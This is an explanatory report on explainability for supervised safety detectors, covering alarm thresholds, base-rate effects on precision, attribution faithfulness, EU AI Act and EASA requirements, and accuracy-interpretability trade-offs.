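# Explainability requirements for supervised detectors in safety-relevant tasks

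## How supervised detectors raise alarms and what an explanation is

A supervised detector is a program that learns from labelled examples to decide whether a condition is present, such as a seizure in a recording of brain activity, an intrusion in a computer network, a pump about to fail or a weapon in a scanned bag. When its score for a new case passes a set level, the detector raises an alarm, and a person usually has to act on it. Regulators, buyers and the people who answer the alarms often want these detectors to be explainable, meaning that a person can find out why a given alarm went off. They disagree about what an explanation should show and how much accuracy a detector loses by providing one. Both questions depend on how the detector gets from data to an alarm.

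### From labelled examples to an alarm

Training starts from past cases, each with a list of measurements, called features, and a label assigned by a person, such as "attack" or "normal". Logistic regression, which the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets out step by step, is one of the most popular methods for learning from such cases. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The total, z, can be any number, so the model puts it through the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose values lie between 0 and 1, and treats the output as the probability p that the condition is present. Equivalently, z is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). This matters for explanations because the features' contributions add up on the log-odds scale, not on the probability scale.

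Training means finding good weights. For every past case, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The penalty for an attack is 0.01 if the model gave it a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The program then adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this until further adjustments stop helping. A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with many layers of them and may have tens of millions of weights, but it is trained in the same way and also produces a score. Both procedures weight features by how they help predict the labels, without checking whether the features have anything to do with the cause of the condition.

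A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. The usual threshold of 0.5 makes sense when the two classes are about equally common and the two kinds of error are about equally serious, which is seldom true of attacks or tumours. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the extreme case with a detector that counts every big red nose as a clown, which misses no clowns but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. *Mathematics of Data Science* calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". Two factories could run the same model on the same readings and get different alarms because their managers chose different thresholds, so part of the reason for any alarm lies outside the model.

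Unsupervised anomaly detectors also compare a score with a threshold, but they learn what normal data look like and need no labelled faults. In the simplest version for sensor data, described in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the detector estimates what a sensor should read and raises an alarm when the actual reading differs from the estimate by more than the threshold. Other versions look for readings that are normal in general but unusual for the time they occur, or for sensors whose readings no longer vary together as they normally do.

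Such a detector can flag a fault that nobody has ever seen, but its alarm means only that something is unusual, and unusual things are often harmless. Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen (2023), in *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection*, use the example of a bank whose fraud detector flags payments that are larger than any before or come from new places. A legitimate customer who buys a car on holiday would trigger it for both reasons.

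A supervised detector can name the fault it finds. To tell several faults apart, the model keeps a separate set of weights for each one, turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and reports the fault with the highest probability. This requires labelled examples of every fault, which Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, consider often impractical to supply. Because the probabilities must sum to 1 over the faults in the training data, the model also labels a new kind of fault as one of the faults it was trained on. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace this kind of problem to the closed-world assumption, which is that data in use will resemble data in training. Their example is a traffic-sign detector built for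 Europe that is shown a Chinese sign. They review monitors that run beside a trained model and flag inputs unlike its training data, which amounts to attaching an anomaly detector to a supervised one.

### Why most alarms are false when the condition is rare

Three rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Published false alarm rates need careful reading because some papers define the term differently. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that some intrusion detection papers use it for the share of alarms that are wrong, and others use it for the share of attacks missed.

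The difference is large when the condition is rare. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are correct, so precision is about 1%. The false alarm rate is 1% on the usual definition, the share of negative cases that raise an alarm, and 99% if it is defined as the share of alarms that are wrong. Overall accuracy is 99%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%.

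*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. If p is the share of cases in which the condition is present (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising the detection rate in the example from 99% to 100% therefore leaves precision at about 1%, while halving the false alarm rate nearly doubles it. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one false alarm per 10,000 normal events.

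People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge a test by its accuracy, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this to computer security, using a hypothetical site that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits how useful such a detector can be far more than the detection rate does. He assumed these frequencies, but the argument depends only on intrusions being rare.

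Real detectors show the same drop in precision when positive cases are rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 11 teams trained supervised detectors to spot early cancerous changes in images of the gullet. The winning detector had an AUC of 0.920. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the full test set, where roughly one image in eight showed disease, 32% of the winner's alarms were correct at the threshold that caught 90% of the diseased images. When the organisers resampled the test images to one diseased image per 100 normal ones, which is closer to routine check-ups, precision fell to 3.5%, and no team reached 4%. The published counts imply that about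 27% of normal images raised an alarm at that threshold, which the AUC alone does not show.

Papers disagree about whether this counts against AUC. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015) simulated a classifier on balanced and imbalanced data. At the threshold where it found half the positives, 75% of its alarms were correct on the balanced data and 25% on the imbalanced data, but the ROC curve, from which AUC is calculated, was the same for both. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024) counts this as an advantage, because guessing scores 0.5 at any base rate. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a heart condition with 471 negative cases for each positive one, offers a sensible compromise. It chose its models by average precision, which summarizes precision across thresholds,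 and also reported AUC. AUC is a fair way to compare how well two models rank cases, but a hospital or security team needs the base rate and the threshold to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

At 12 alerts an hour, the pace Erbacher assumes, a security analyst would need about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour shifts, to sort the 10,098 alarms in the example and find the 99 attacks among them. Erbacher estimates that a large site that inspected every packet of its 2011 traffic, with a false alarm on 0.37% of packets, would need nearly 37,000 analysts on duty at once. Few sites would raise alarms packet by packet, and Erbacher grants that coarser units are less troublesome, but the workload from false alarms can still make an impressive detector unusable.

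Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more attacks. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a supervised detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. The paper advises accepting the extra alarms and having analysts sift them, because missing an attack is worse. The first reason for wanting explanations is that they can speed up this sifting, although they do not change the detector's precision. An analyst who can see what triggered an alarm may be able to dismiss it in seconds, while one who sees only a score of 0.97 has to investigate from scratch.

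### One alarm, explained

For example, a machine-fault detector might use logistic regression on readings from three sensors. The readings are in standard deviations above the usual level, so 0 is ordinary and 2.0 is high. The model's constant term is −3.

| Sensor | Reading | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.40 |
| Temperature | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| Pressure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

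The contributions sum to 3.65. Adding the constant gives a score of 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.66. The detector raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but would not at 0.7.

This model is interpretable, meaning that a person can read and follow its computation. The list of weights is a global explanation because it describes how the model treats every machine. The column of contributions explains only this alarm, which makes it a local explanation. It is also an attribution, a set of scores for how much each feature added to the output. Vibration contributed about two-thirds of the 3.65, temperature about one-third, and pressure almost nothing.

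If vibration alone had been at its usual level, the probability would have been 0.15, and if temperature alone had been, it would have been 0.37. Neither would have raised an alarm. The alarm therefore depended on both readings being unusual, which a reader who saw only "main cause: vibration" would miss. Even in this simple case, the attribution depends on what counts as an ordinary reading. If the engineers measured vibration from a different zero point and adjusted the constant to match, the detector would raise the same alarms, but the contributions would change.

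Most detectors that process images, sound or network traffic are harder to interpret. The winning entry in the contest that Jaspers and colleagues describe averaged the outputs of 40 neural networks, and no one can understand how it works by inspecting the weights. A model is a black box when a person cannot follow how it works, either because it is too complex, like this one, or because its owner keeps it secret. Explaining a black box requires a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. Some methods change the inputs slightly and record how the score changes. Others fit a simple model that approximates the black box for inputs close to a single case. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the score among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result.

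Post-hoc methods can fail in ways that the worked example cannot. A method that sets vibration to zero and leaves temperature high may create an input that no real machine would produce, and the model's output for that input need not be relevant to real machines. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, blame unreliable attributions on such unrealistic changes and on methods that ignore how readings depend on one another and on time.

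Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually used. The contributions in the machine example are faithful by construction, since they are the numbers the detector added up. Li and colleagues' bank example shows an unfaithful explanation. The detector uses the size and place of a payment, but an explanation method might report that a payment was suspicious because it happened at midnight. This explanation is plausible, and an investigator might well accept it, even though the detector never used the time of day.

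Papers sometimes confuse whether an explanation is faithful to the detector with whether it is correct about the input. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes an image anomaly detector that builds explanations from its own scores, without a separate explanation method. The paper calls these explanations largely faithful because the type of anomaly they indicate matches the true type in 73.8% of cases. But that figure also depends on the detector's accuracy. If the detector mistakes a structural anomaly for a logical one, a faithful explanation will repeat the mistake and count as a failure. The reuse of the detector's own scores is better evidence of faithfulness than this figure.

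The vocabulary is not settled either. *A Feature Engineering Approach for Business Impact-Oriented Failure Detection* (2025), on faults in payment systems, observes that the literature draws no clear line between "interpretable" and "explainable", and Li and colleagues use the words interchangeably. Keeping "interpretable" for models that a person can follow directly is useful because it marks the cases in which nobody has to check whether a separate explanation method describes the model correctly.

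### Three questions an explanation may answer

An engineer who receives the machine alarm could want to know why the model raised it, what is wrong with the machine, or what to do. The contributions show only that the model raised the alarm because vibration and temperature were high and it gives both a lot of weight. A worn bearing, a misaligned shaft, or a loose sensor on a hot afternoon could each produce those readings, and the contributions would be identical in all three cases. Even the 9,999 false alarms in the network example could all have explanations that are faithful to the model.

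When a supervised detector reports a "bearing fault", it means that the readings resemble past cases that someone labeled that way. An engineer still has to check whether the current case really is like them. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat root-cause analysis, the search for what started the problem, as a task with its own tests.

How much an explanation of the model helps with diagnosis depends on what the features mean to the reader. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026) describes an alarm, with a score of 0.9911, about a connection between points 17 and 1199 in a network. The attribution identifies the two endpoints and a moment four time steps before the period under examination. The paper presents this as exactly what an analyst needs to triage, audit or dismiss the alarm. That seems overstated, because the attribution shows the analyst where and when to look but not whether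 the cause is an intruder or something harmless, such as a newly installed printer.

*PROVEX* (2025) gives a more useful example, an explanation of a security alert that highlights a web server program starting a command shell, which then read sensitive files and opened an outside connection. The paper calls this the "who, what, why" of the alert, although the "why" is still about the model, which flagged the sequence because it was unusual given past behaviour. The explanation is valuable because a security analyst knows there is seldom an innocent reason for a web server to do this. The analyst still has to make the diagnosis, but can do so quickly because of how the explanation presents the facts. Li and colleagues report a similar division of labour from earlier work by Sipple and Youssef, in which an algorithm generates the explanation and an expert combines it with their own knowledge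 to identify the condition and choose the treatment.

Choosing a treatment requires information that none of the detectors in these examples has. Whether to stop the machine now or run it until the weekend depends on the cost of a stoppage, the stock of spare parts and the danger to anyone nearby. Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar describe intervention as a separate stage after detection and interpretation, and find that in complex systems it still depends mostly on human experts. A maintenance crew that asks for an explainable detector may want help choosing a treatment, but a supplier can meet the literal request with a table of contributions that doesn't provide it.

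## Why laws and safety standards ask for explanations

Laws and safety standards that ask for explanations differ in who should receive one and what that person should be able to do with it. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many safety detectors. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, such as a company that sells seizure detectors, from the deployer, which uses it, such as a hospital that buys them.

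### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output.

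The words "where applicable" give providers a lot of discretion. Article 13 does not require them to use an interpretable model or to attach an attribution to each alarm. A provider could argue that a black box complies if the instructions explain what an alarm means, how often alarms are wrong and when to distrust them. For many purposes, that would be more useful to the hospital than a table of feature contributions. But a provider could also report only an AUC as its measure of accuracy, and the hospital could not work out from that how many false alarms to expect.

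Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness alone may not prevent over-reliance, since a nurse who knows that people over-trust monitors can still over-trust the one she is using. Some experiments have also found that explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong output.

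Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An organisation could give such an explanation without describing the model's weights. The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure (digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity). It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and data protection law is the most likely example. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) points out that both the EU and UK versions of that law already entitle people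 to explanations of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

### Which detectors the Act covers, and from when

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed most of this. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to products, such as medical devices, under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Omnibus's stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the arrival of the standards, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

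Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The Digital Omnibus postpones some duties for high-risk systems, but only those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and no amendment changes it.

The right to an explanation may have little effect for now, however. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is among the postponed provisions. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. On a natural reading, someone who asks for an explanation today is asking about a system the Act does not yet cover, although a court could decide otherwise.

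The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which often determines whether a system is high-risk. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The new wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds that a component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The provider determines that purpose. The recitals, which guide interpretation, exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation.

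Two copies of the same vibration detector could therefore have different legal status. A copy sold to stop a press before it injures someone has a safety function, while a copy sold to reduce stoppages does not. If the second copy's failure would endanger someone, it could still qualify under the other half of the definition, which remains in place. It is debatable whether a missed alarm counts as endangering people when the danger comes from the machine.

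Applied to particular detectors, the rules give a patchy result.

| Detector | Place in the Act | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure detector that needs outside certification as a medical device | Annex I, Section A | From 2 August 2028 | No |
| Safety monitor for water pressure in a public supply | Annex III, point 2 | From 2 December 2027 | No, excepted |
| Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency | Annex III, point 5 | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
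| Fault detector serving as a safety component of a machine | Annex I, Section B | Only through machinery law | No |
| Weapon detector in an airport bag scanner | Annex I, Section B | Only through aviation security law | No |
| Network intrusion detector used solely for cybersecurity | Usually not high-risk | No | No |

The last row follows from recital 55 of the Act, under which components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. The machinery row is new because the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The first row could also change, because the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 where product laws in Section A already give equal protection.

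The right to an explanation therefore does not cover most safety detectors. Their makers will mainly have to satisfy Articles 13 and 14, or equivalent provisions in another law, which are meant for the people who operate the detector.

### What the aviation agency asks for

Aviation guidance describes what operators need in more detail. Aviation detectors may look for other aircraft or for debris on a runway, two uses listed in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Articles 13 and 14 of the Act do not apply to these detectors directly, but aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning (2024). The paper is guidance for companies that will seek approval, and is not yet binding.

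Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides explainability by audience. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need "development and post-operations" explainability. The company seeking approval should list these people, work out what each needs to know and choose methods to match. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help find remaining bias and help show that the model does nothing unintended. They may cover the model as a whole (global) or a single output (local).

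Several of the requirements under this heading concern monitoring and records. The system should indicate its confidence in each output and check that its inputs stay within the conditions for which its performance is guaranteed. Hodge and colleagues review monitors that do this. The system should also provide the data needed to reconstruct, after an accident, the sequence of inputs and outputs and the crew's interactions with it. For airborne systems, this data must be stored in crash-resistant memory. A recording does not explain an alarm by itself, but investigators need it to establish what alarm occurred before they can explain it.

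Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need operational explainability, which is understandable information about how the system reached its result. EASA calls an explanation relevant if its recipient can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. The attribution in the machine-fault example would be relevant only if the engineer could tell from it whether stopping the machine was right. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the context it considered, the sources of its data and the weight it gave to each factor.

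The level of detail should depend on the task, the time available and the user's expertise. A novice may need more than an expert, and a long explanation is useless to a pilot with no time to read it. The user's trust in the system is a less convincing criterion. EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while distrustful users may ask for more. If designers followed this literally, the people most likely to accept a wrong alarm would get the least information to help them question it.

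For EASA, explanation starts with training before the flight, because crews who know how a system works can often interpret its behaviour themselves. During operation, the system should inform the crew before it does something that affects the flight, such as lowering the undercarriage. When time is critical, an explanation may not help until afterwards. A pilot who gets a collision warning needs to know where the other aircraft is, and can find out later which pixels triggered the warning. Users should also be able to request more detail.

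These demands depend on how much the system changes the user's work. EASA sees no need for new explanation mechanisms in its lowest category, where the system only supplements what people perceive, such as a display that detects nearby traffic. Users need them once a system helps people choose between options, but a fully autonomous system has no user to explain itself to. Engineers and investigators need explanations at every level. Many supervised detectors in cockpits might therefore need to be explainable to their certifiers, but only have to meet the existing rules on good displays for their pilots.

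EASA's objectives are weakest on validity. EASA says the company should ensure that each explanation is valid, but it states this objective in a single sentence and, unlike for most of the others, suggests no way to meet it. A clear, relevant and well-timed explanation that misdescribes the model would be worse than none, because the pilot would have no reason to doubt it.

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that explainability and human-centred design are key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. The proposal would initially limit how critical a function AI may perform, and would bar safety-related systems from learning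 in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further in the same article and calls black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical uses.

A second proposal is meant to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation, but the summary of its work that EASA prepared for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) does not list one. The summary does list the proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA published on 3 June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, the new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent, and to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

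Regulators in other fields divide explanations in a similar way. The *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, describes a workshop whose participants thought global explanations were more useful to regulators and local ones more useful to clinicians.

### Explanations as evidence in a safety case

A certifier has to decide what an explanation proves. In many industries, certifiers do this as part of reviewing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument is broken into narrower and narrower claims until a test, an analysis or a record can support each one, so that reviewers can challenge any step.

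*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), by Jia, McDermid and colleagues at the University of York, works through the example of a system that advises intensive care staff on when to wean a patient from a mechanical ventilator. A patient who comes off too early may be unable to breathe adequately, and one who stays on too long faces a growing risk of complications. The model is a black-box neural network trained on past hospital records. Engineers can't test it as they would test ordinary software, because there is no full specification of when a patient is ready.

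Explanations partly fill that gap. An attribution method can show which measurements most influence the model's advice. If doctors consider those measurements relevant to weaning, this supports the narrower claim that the model has learned something clinically sensible. Once the system is in use, a local explanation can help staff notice advice that rests on a faulty reading.

Jia and colleagues conclude that such methods are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. A model can rely on all the right measurements and still combine them badly. It can work well for most patients but fail for a group that was rare in the records, and an average over all patients would hide the failure. If the labels record what doctors did, the model may reproduce their mistakes, which would make its reasoning look familiar to them. The attribution method may also misdescribe the model. A safety case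 therefore needs other evidence to address each of these possibilities, such as tests on new patients, checks on the data and studies of how staff use the advice.

Explanations can therefore undermine a safety case more easily than they can complete one. If a faithful explanation shows that the weaning model depends heavily on which ward the patient is in, that casts doubt on the claim that it has learned medicine, however accurate it was in testing. A sensible-looking explanation removes only one objection. This is compatible with EASA's approach, which treats assurance of the learning process as a prerequisite for explainability. EASA considers explainability impractical without the confidence in the system's performance that this assurance provides.

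### Whether proven accuracy is enough

If regulators have to rely mostly on other evidence, they might drop the demand for explanations and require better tests. The philosopher Alex London defended a version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks they were right to do so because there was good evidence that the drugs helped. Theories about mechanisms in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation is a poorer guide than a careful test of results. London concludes that being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy.

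The first step of this argument is sound, since refusing all unexplained tools would mean giving up a good deal of medicine. The comparison with drugs is weaker on evidence, because drug trials measure what happens to patients, while most tests of detectors measure agreement with labels in stored data. Aspirin is also the same substance in every hospital, but a detector may have to work with different scanners, patients and record-keeping habits. These differences are not much of an objection to London's principle, which asks for validation in a specific use, but few published accuracy figures satisfy it.

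The principle can be very hard to apply to rare conditions. If a detector misses a share p of attacks, its chance of catching all of n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, a tester needs about 300 attacks without a single miss, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. In a network with 100 attacks per million events, that would require about 3 million events. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attacks. Even then, the result would cover only attacks like those in the test. Explanations can reveal that a detector relies on something that is likely to fail on untested cases, though they cannot supply those cases.

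Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, criticize the use of post-hoc explanations to justify decisions about individual patients. A heat map over a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung, but it does not show which feature in that area affected the model's output. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume it was the feature a doctor would have relied on. They recommend thorough validation on data from several sites instead.

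This criticism applies directly to some official advice. *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a detector that gives a probability of cancer and mapping tools that show the radiologist the suspect region. The map is useful for finding where to look, but it is not a reason to believe the detector. The medical team also receives information about the system's performance, which Ghassemi and colleagues would presumably consider more important.

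The argument by Ghassemi and colleagues covers only the methods available in 2021. It does not address interpretable models, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions in place of black boxes with added explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model and audit its behaviour across many cases. This use is close to the first half of EASA's division. The main disagreement is about the second half, the explanation that accompanies a single alarm.

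A 2026 paper in the journal *Minds and Machines* argues that explanations and good results are not separate goals, because outcomes suffer without explanations. This is plausible because outcomes depend on how people respond to an alarm as well as on the detector's accuracy. A well-tested detector does no good if its users ignore or misunderstand it. But it does not follow that an explanation will improve their response.

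In the earlier network example, explanations could help or hurt. If they cut the time per alarm from five minutes to one, the analyst's 840 hours of sifting would shrink to about 168, a large gain for a team that otherwise could not keep up. But if misleading explanations also led the analyst to dismiss 10 of the 99 real attacks that the detector had caught, the detection rate of the detector and analyst together would fall from 99% to 89%. Which effect is larger depends on the explanations and the analyst, and only a test of the two together can show it. London could accept such a test because it measures results, and an explanation that improved them would be justified by his own standard.

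The claim that people are owed reasons does not depend on outcomes in this way. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases it on people's interest in being able to look after themselves under rules that others apply to them. They need to know the rules to plan around them, and the reasons for a decision against them to contest a mistake. Under Recital 171 of the AI Act, an explanation should similarly give people a basis for exercising their rights.

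High accuracy does not solve this problem. If the network's 10,098 alarms were accusations against employees, 99% of the accused would be innocent, and learning that the system was right about 99% of all events would not help them. They would need to know what they were accused of and on what evidence. That might not require an explanation of the model. A manager could meet most of that need by checking the logs and giving the employee an independent reason for the accusation. Reporting only a score of 0.97 would not be enough, even with a faithful attribution. However, an explanation detailed enough to help an innocent person contest an alarm may also help a guilty person avoid the next one.

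The argument that people are owed reasons for decisions that affect them has little bearing on many industrial detectors, which monitor equipment such as pumps. This may be why Article 86 leaves out critical infrastructure, but the exception also covers decisions that directly affect people. If a grid operator cuts off a household's electricity because of a safety detector's false alarm, the household is affected as directly as a rejected job applicant, and Article 86 gives it no right to know why.

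## What mathematics says about accuracy and explanations

The AI Act lets a provider sell a black-box detector and attach an attribution to each alarm. Mathematics does not support the claim that, in general, an interpretable model would make more errors, or that the attribution gives the person who receives the alarm the information they need. The provider could use both claims to defend this choice, and mathematics helps to show when each is likely to hold.

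### Why a simpler model can be more accurate

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on the models that a training program may choose from. For example, the program might be limited to decision trees with at most five questions, rather than all decision trees. The paper does not commit to one definition of interpretability, and its results hold for any definition that does not depend on the training data.

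The error rate of a trained model on new cases has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data.

Restricting the class to interpretable models can raise approximation error but never lower it, because the full class already contains the best interpretable model. The restriction tends to lower estimation error. Training picks the model that does best on past cases, and some models do well on those by luck. A more varied class is more likely to contain a model that fits a coincidence in the data, such as three pumps that all failed on a Tuesday.

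A standard upper limit on estimation error is roughly proportional to √(C/m), where m is the number of training cases and C is the VC dimension of the model class. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the models in the class can label in every possible way. An interpretable class never has a larger VC dimension than the full class that contains it.

Hypothetical figures for a pump-failure detector show how the balance can change. They assume that estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, as the limit does.

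| | Interpretable class | Full class |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 6% | 4% |
| Estimation error, 1,000 cases | 1% | 5% |
| Total error, 1,000 cases | 7% | 9% |
| Estimation error, 100,000 cases | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Total error, 100,000 cases | 6.1% | 4.5% |

The interpretable model is more accurate with 1,000 cases but less accurate with 100,000. Detectors of rare conditions may have less data than they seem to, since a million network events with 100 attacks contain only 100 examples of an attack.

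Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible. They add that the limit is a worst case, and that the model a program finds can do much better. A neural network with tens of millions of weights has a very large capacity but may still have a small estimation error, so its size alone is no reason to expect a short rule list to beat it.

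Restricting a detector to an interpretable class of models can increase both the error of the best model in the class and the estimation error, which comes from choosing a model with limited data. If some model in the full class makes almost no errors, the upper bound on estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class and m is the number of training cases. With 10,000 training cases and ignoring constants, a full class with a capacity of 100 would then have a bound of about 1%. An interpretable class with a capacity of 10, whose best model still makes errors, would have a bound of about 3%. This could happen with a detector for an object that is always visible but hard to describe in a short rule.

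A good interpretable model may also exist but be very hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "raise an alarm if A and B, or C and D, or E and F", where each alternative can combine any number of conditions. Under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can reliably find an accurate rule of this form, even when a perfect one exists. But each such rule is equivalent to a long list of requirements that must all hold, each of the form "A or C or E", and a program can learn such a list quickly from enough data. With 20 yes-or-no measurements, the list could draw on 64,000 possible requirements. It can raise exactly the same alarms as the short rule, but hardly anyone could follow it.

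### When many models are about equally good

The approximation error that a restriction adds depends on the problem. Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues argue that for many problems this error is almost zero, because so many models are about equally good that some are likely to be simple.

Their argument uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin, θ, of the lowest in the class:

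error of the model ≤ lowest error + θ

If the best model is wrong on 10% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model that is wrong on at most 11%. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to this set.

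*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) begins with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the full class. If the full class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 is enough for at least a 99% chance that the best simple model nearly matches the best model overall, apart from error due to limited data. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models.

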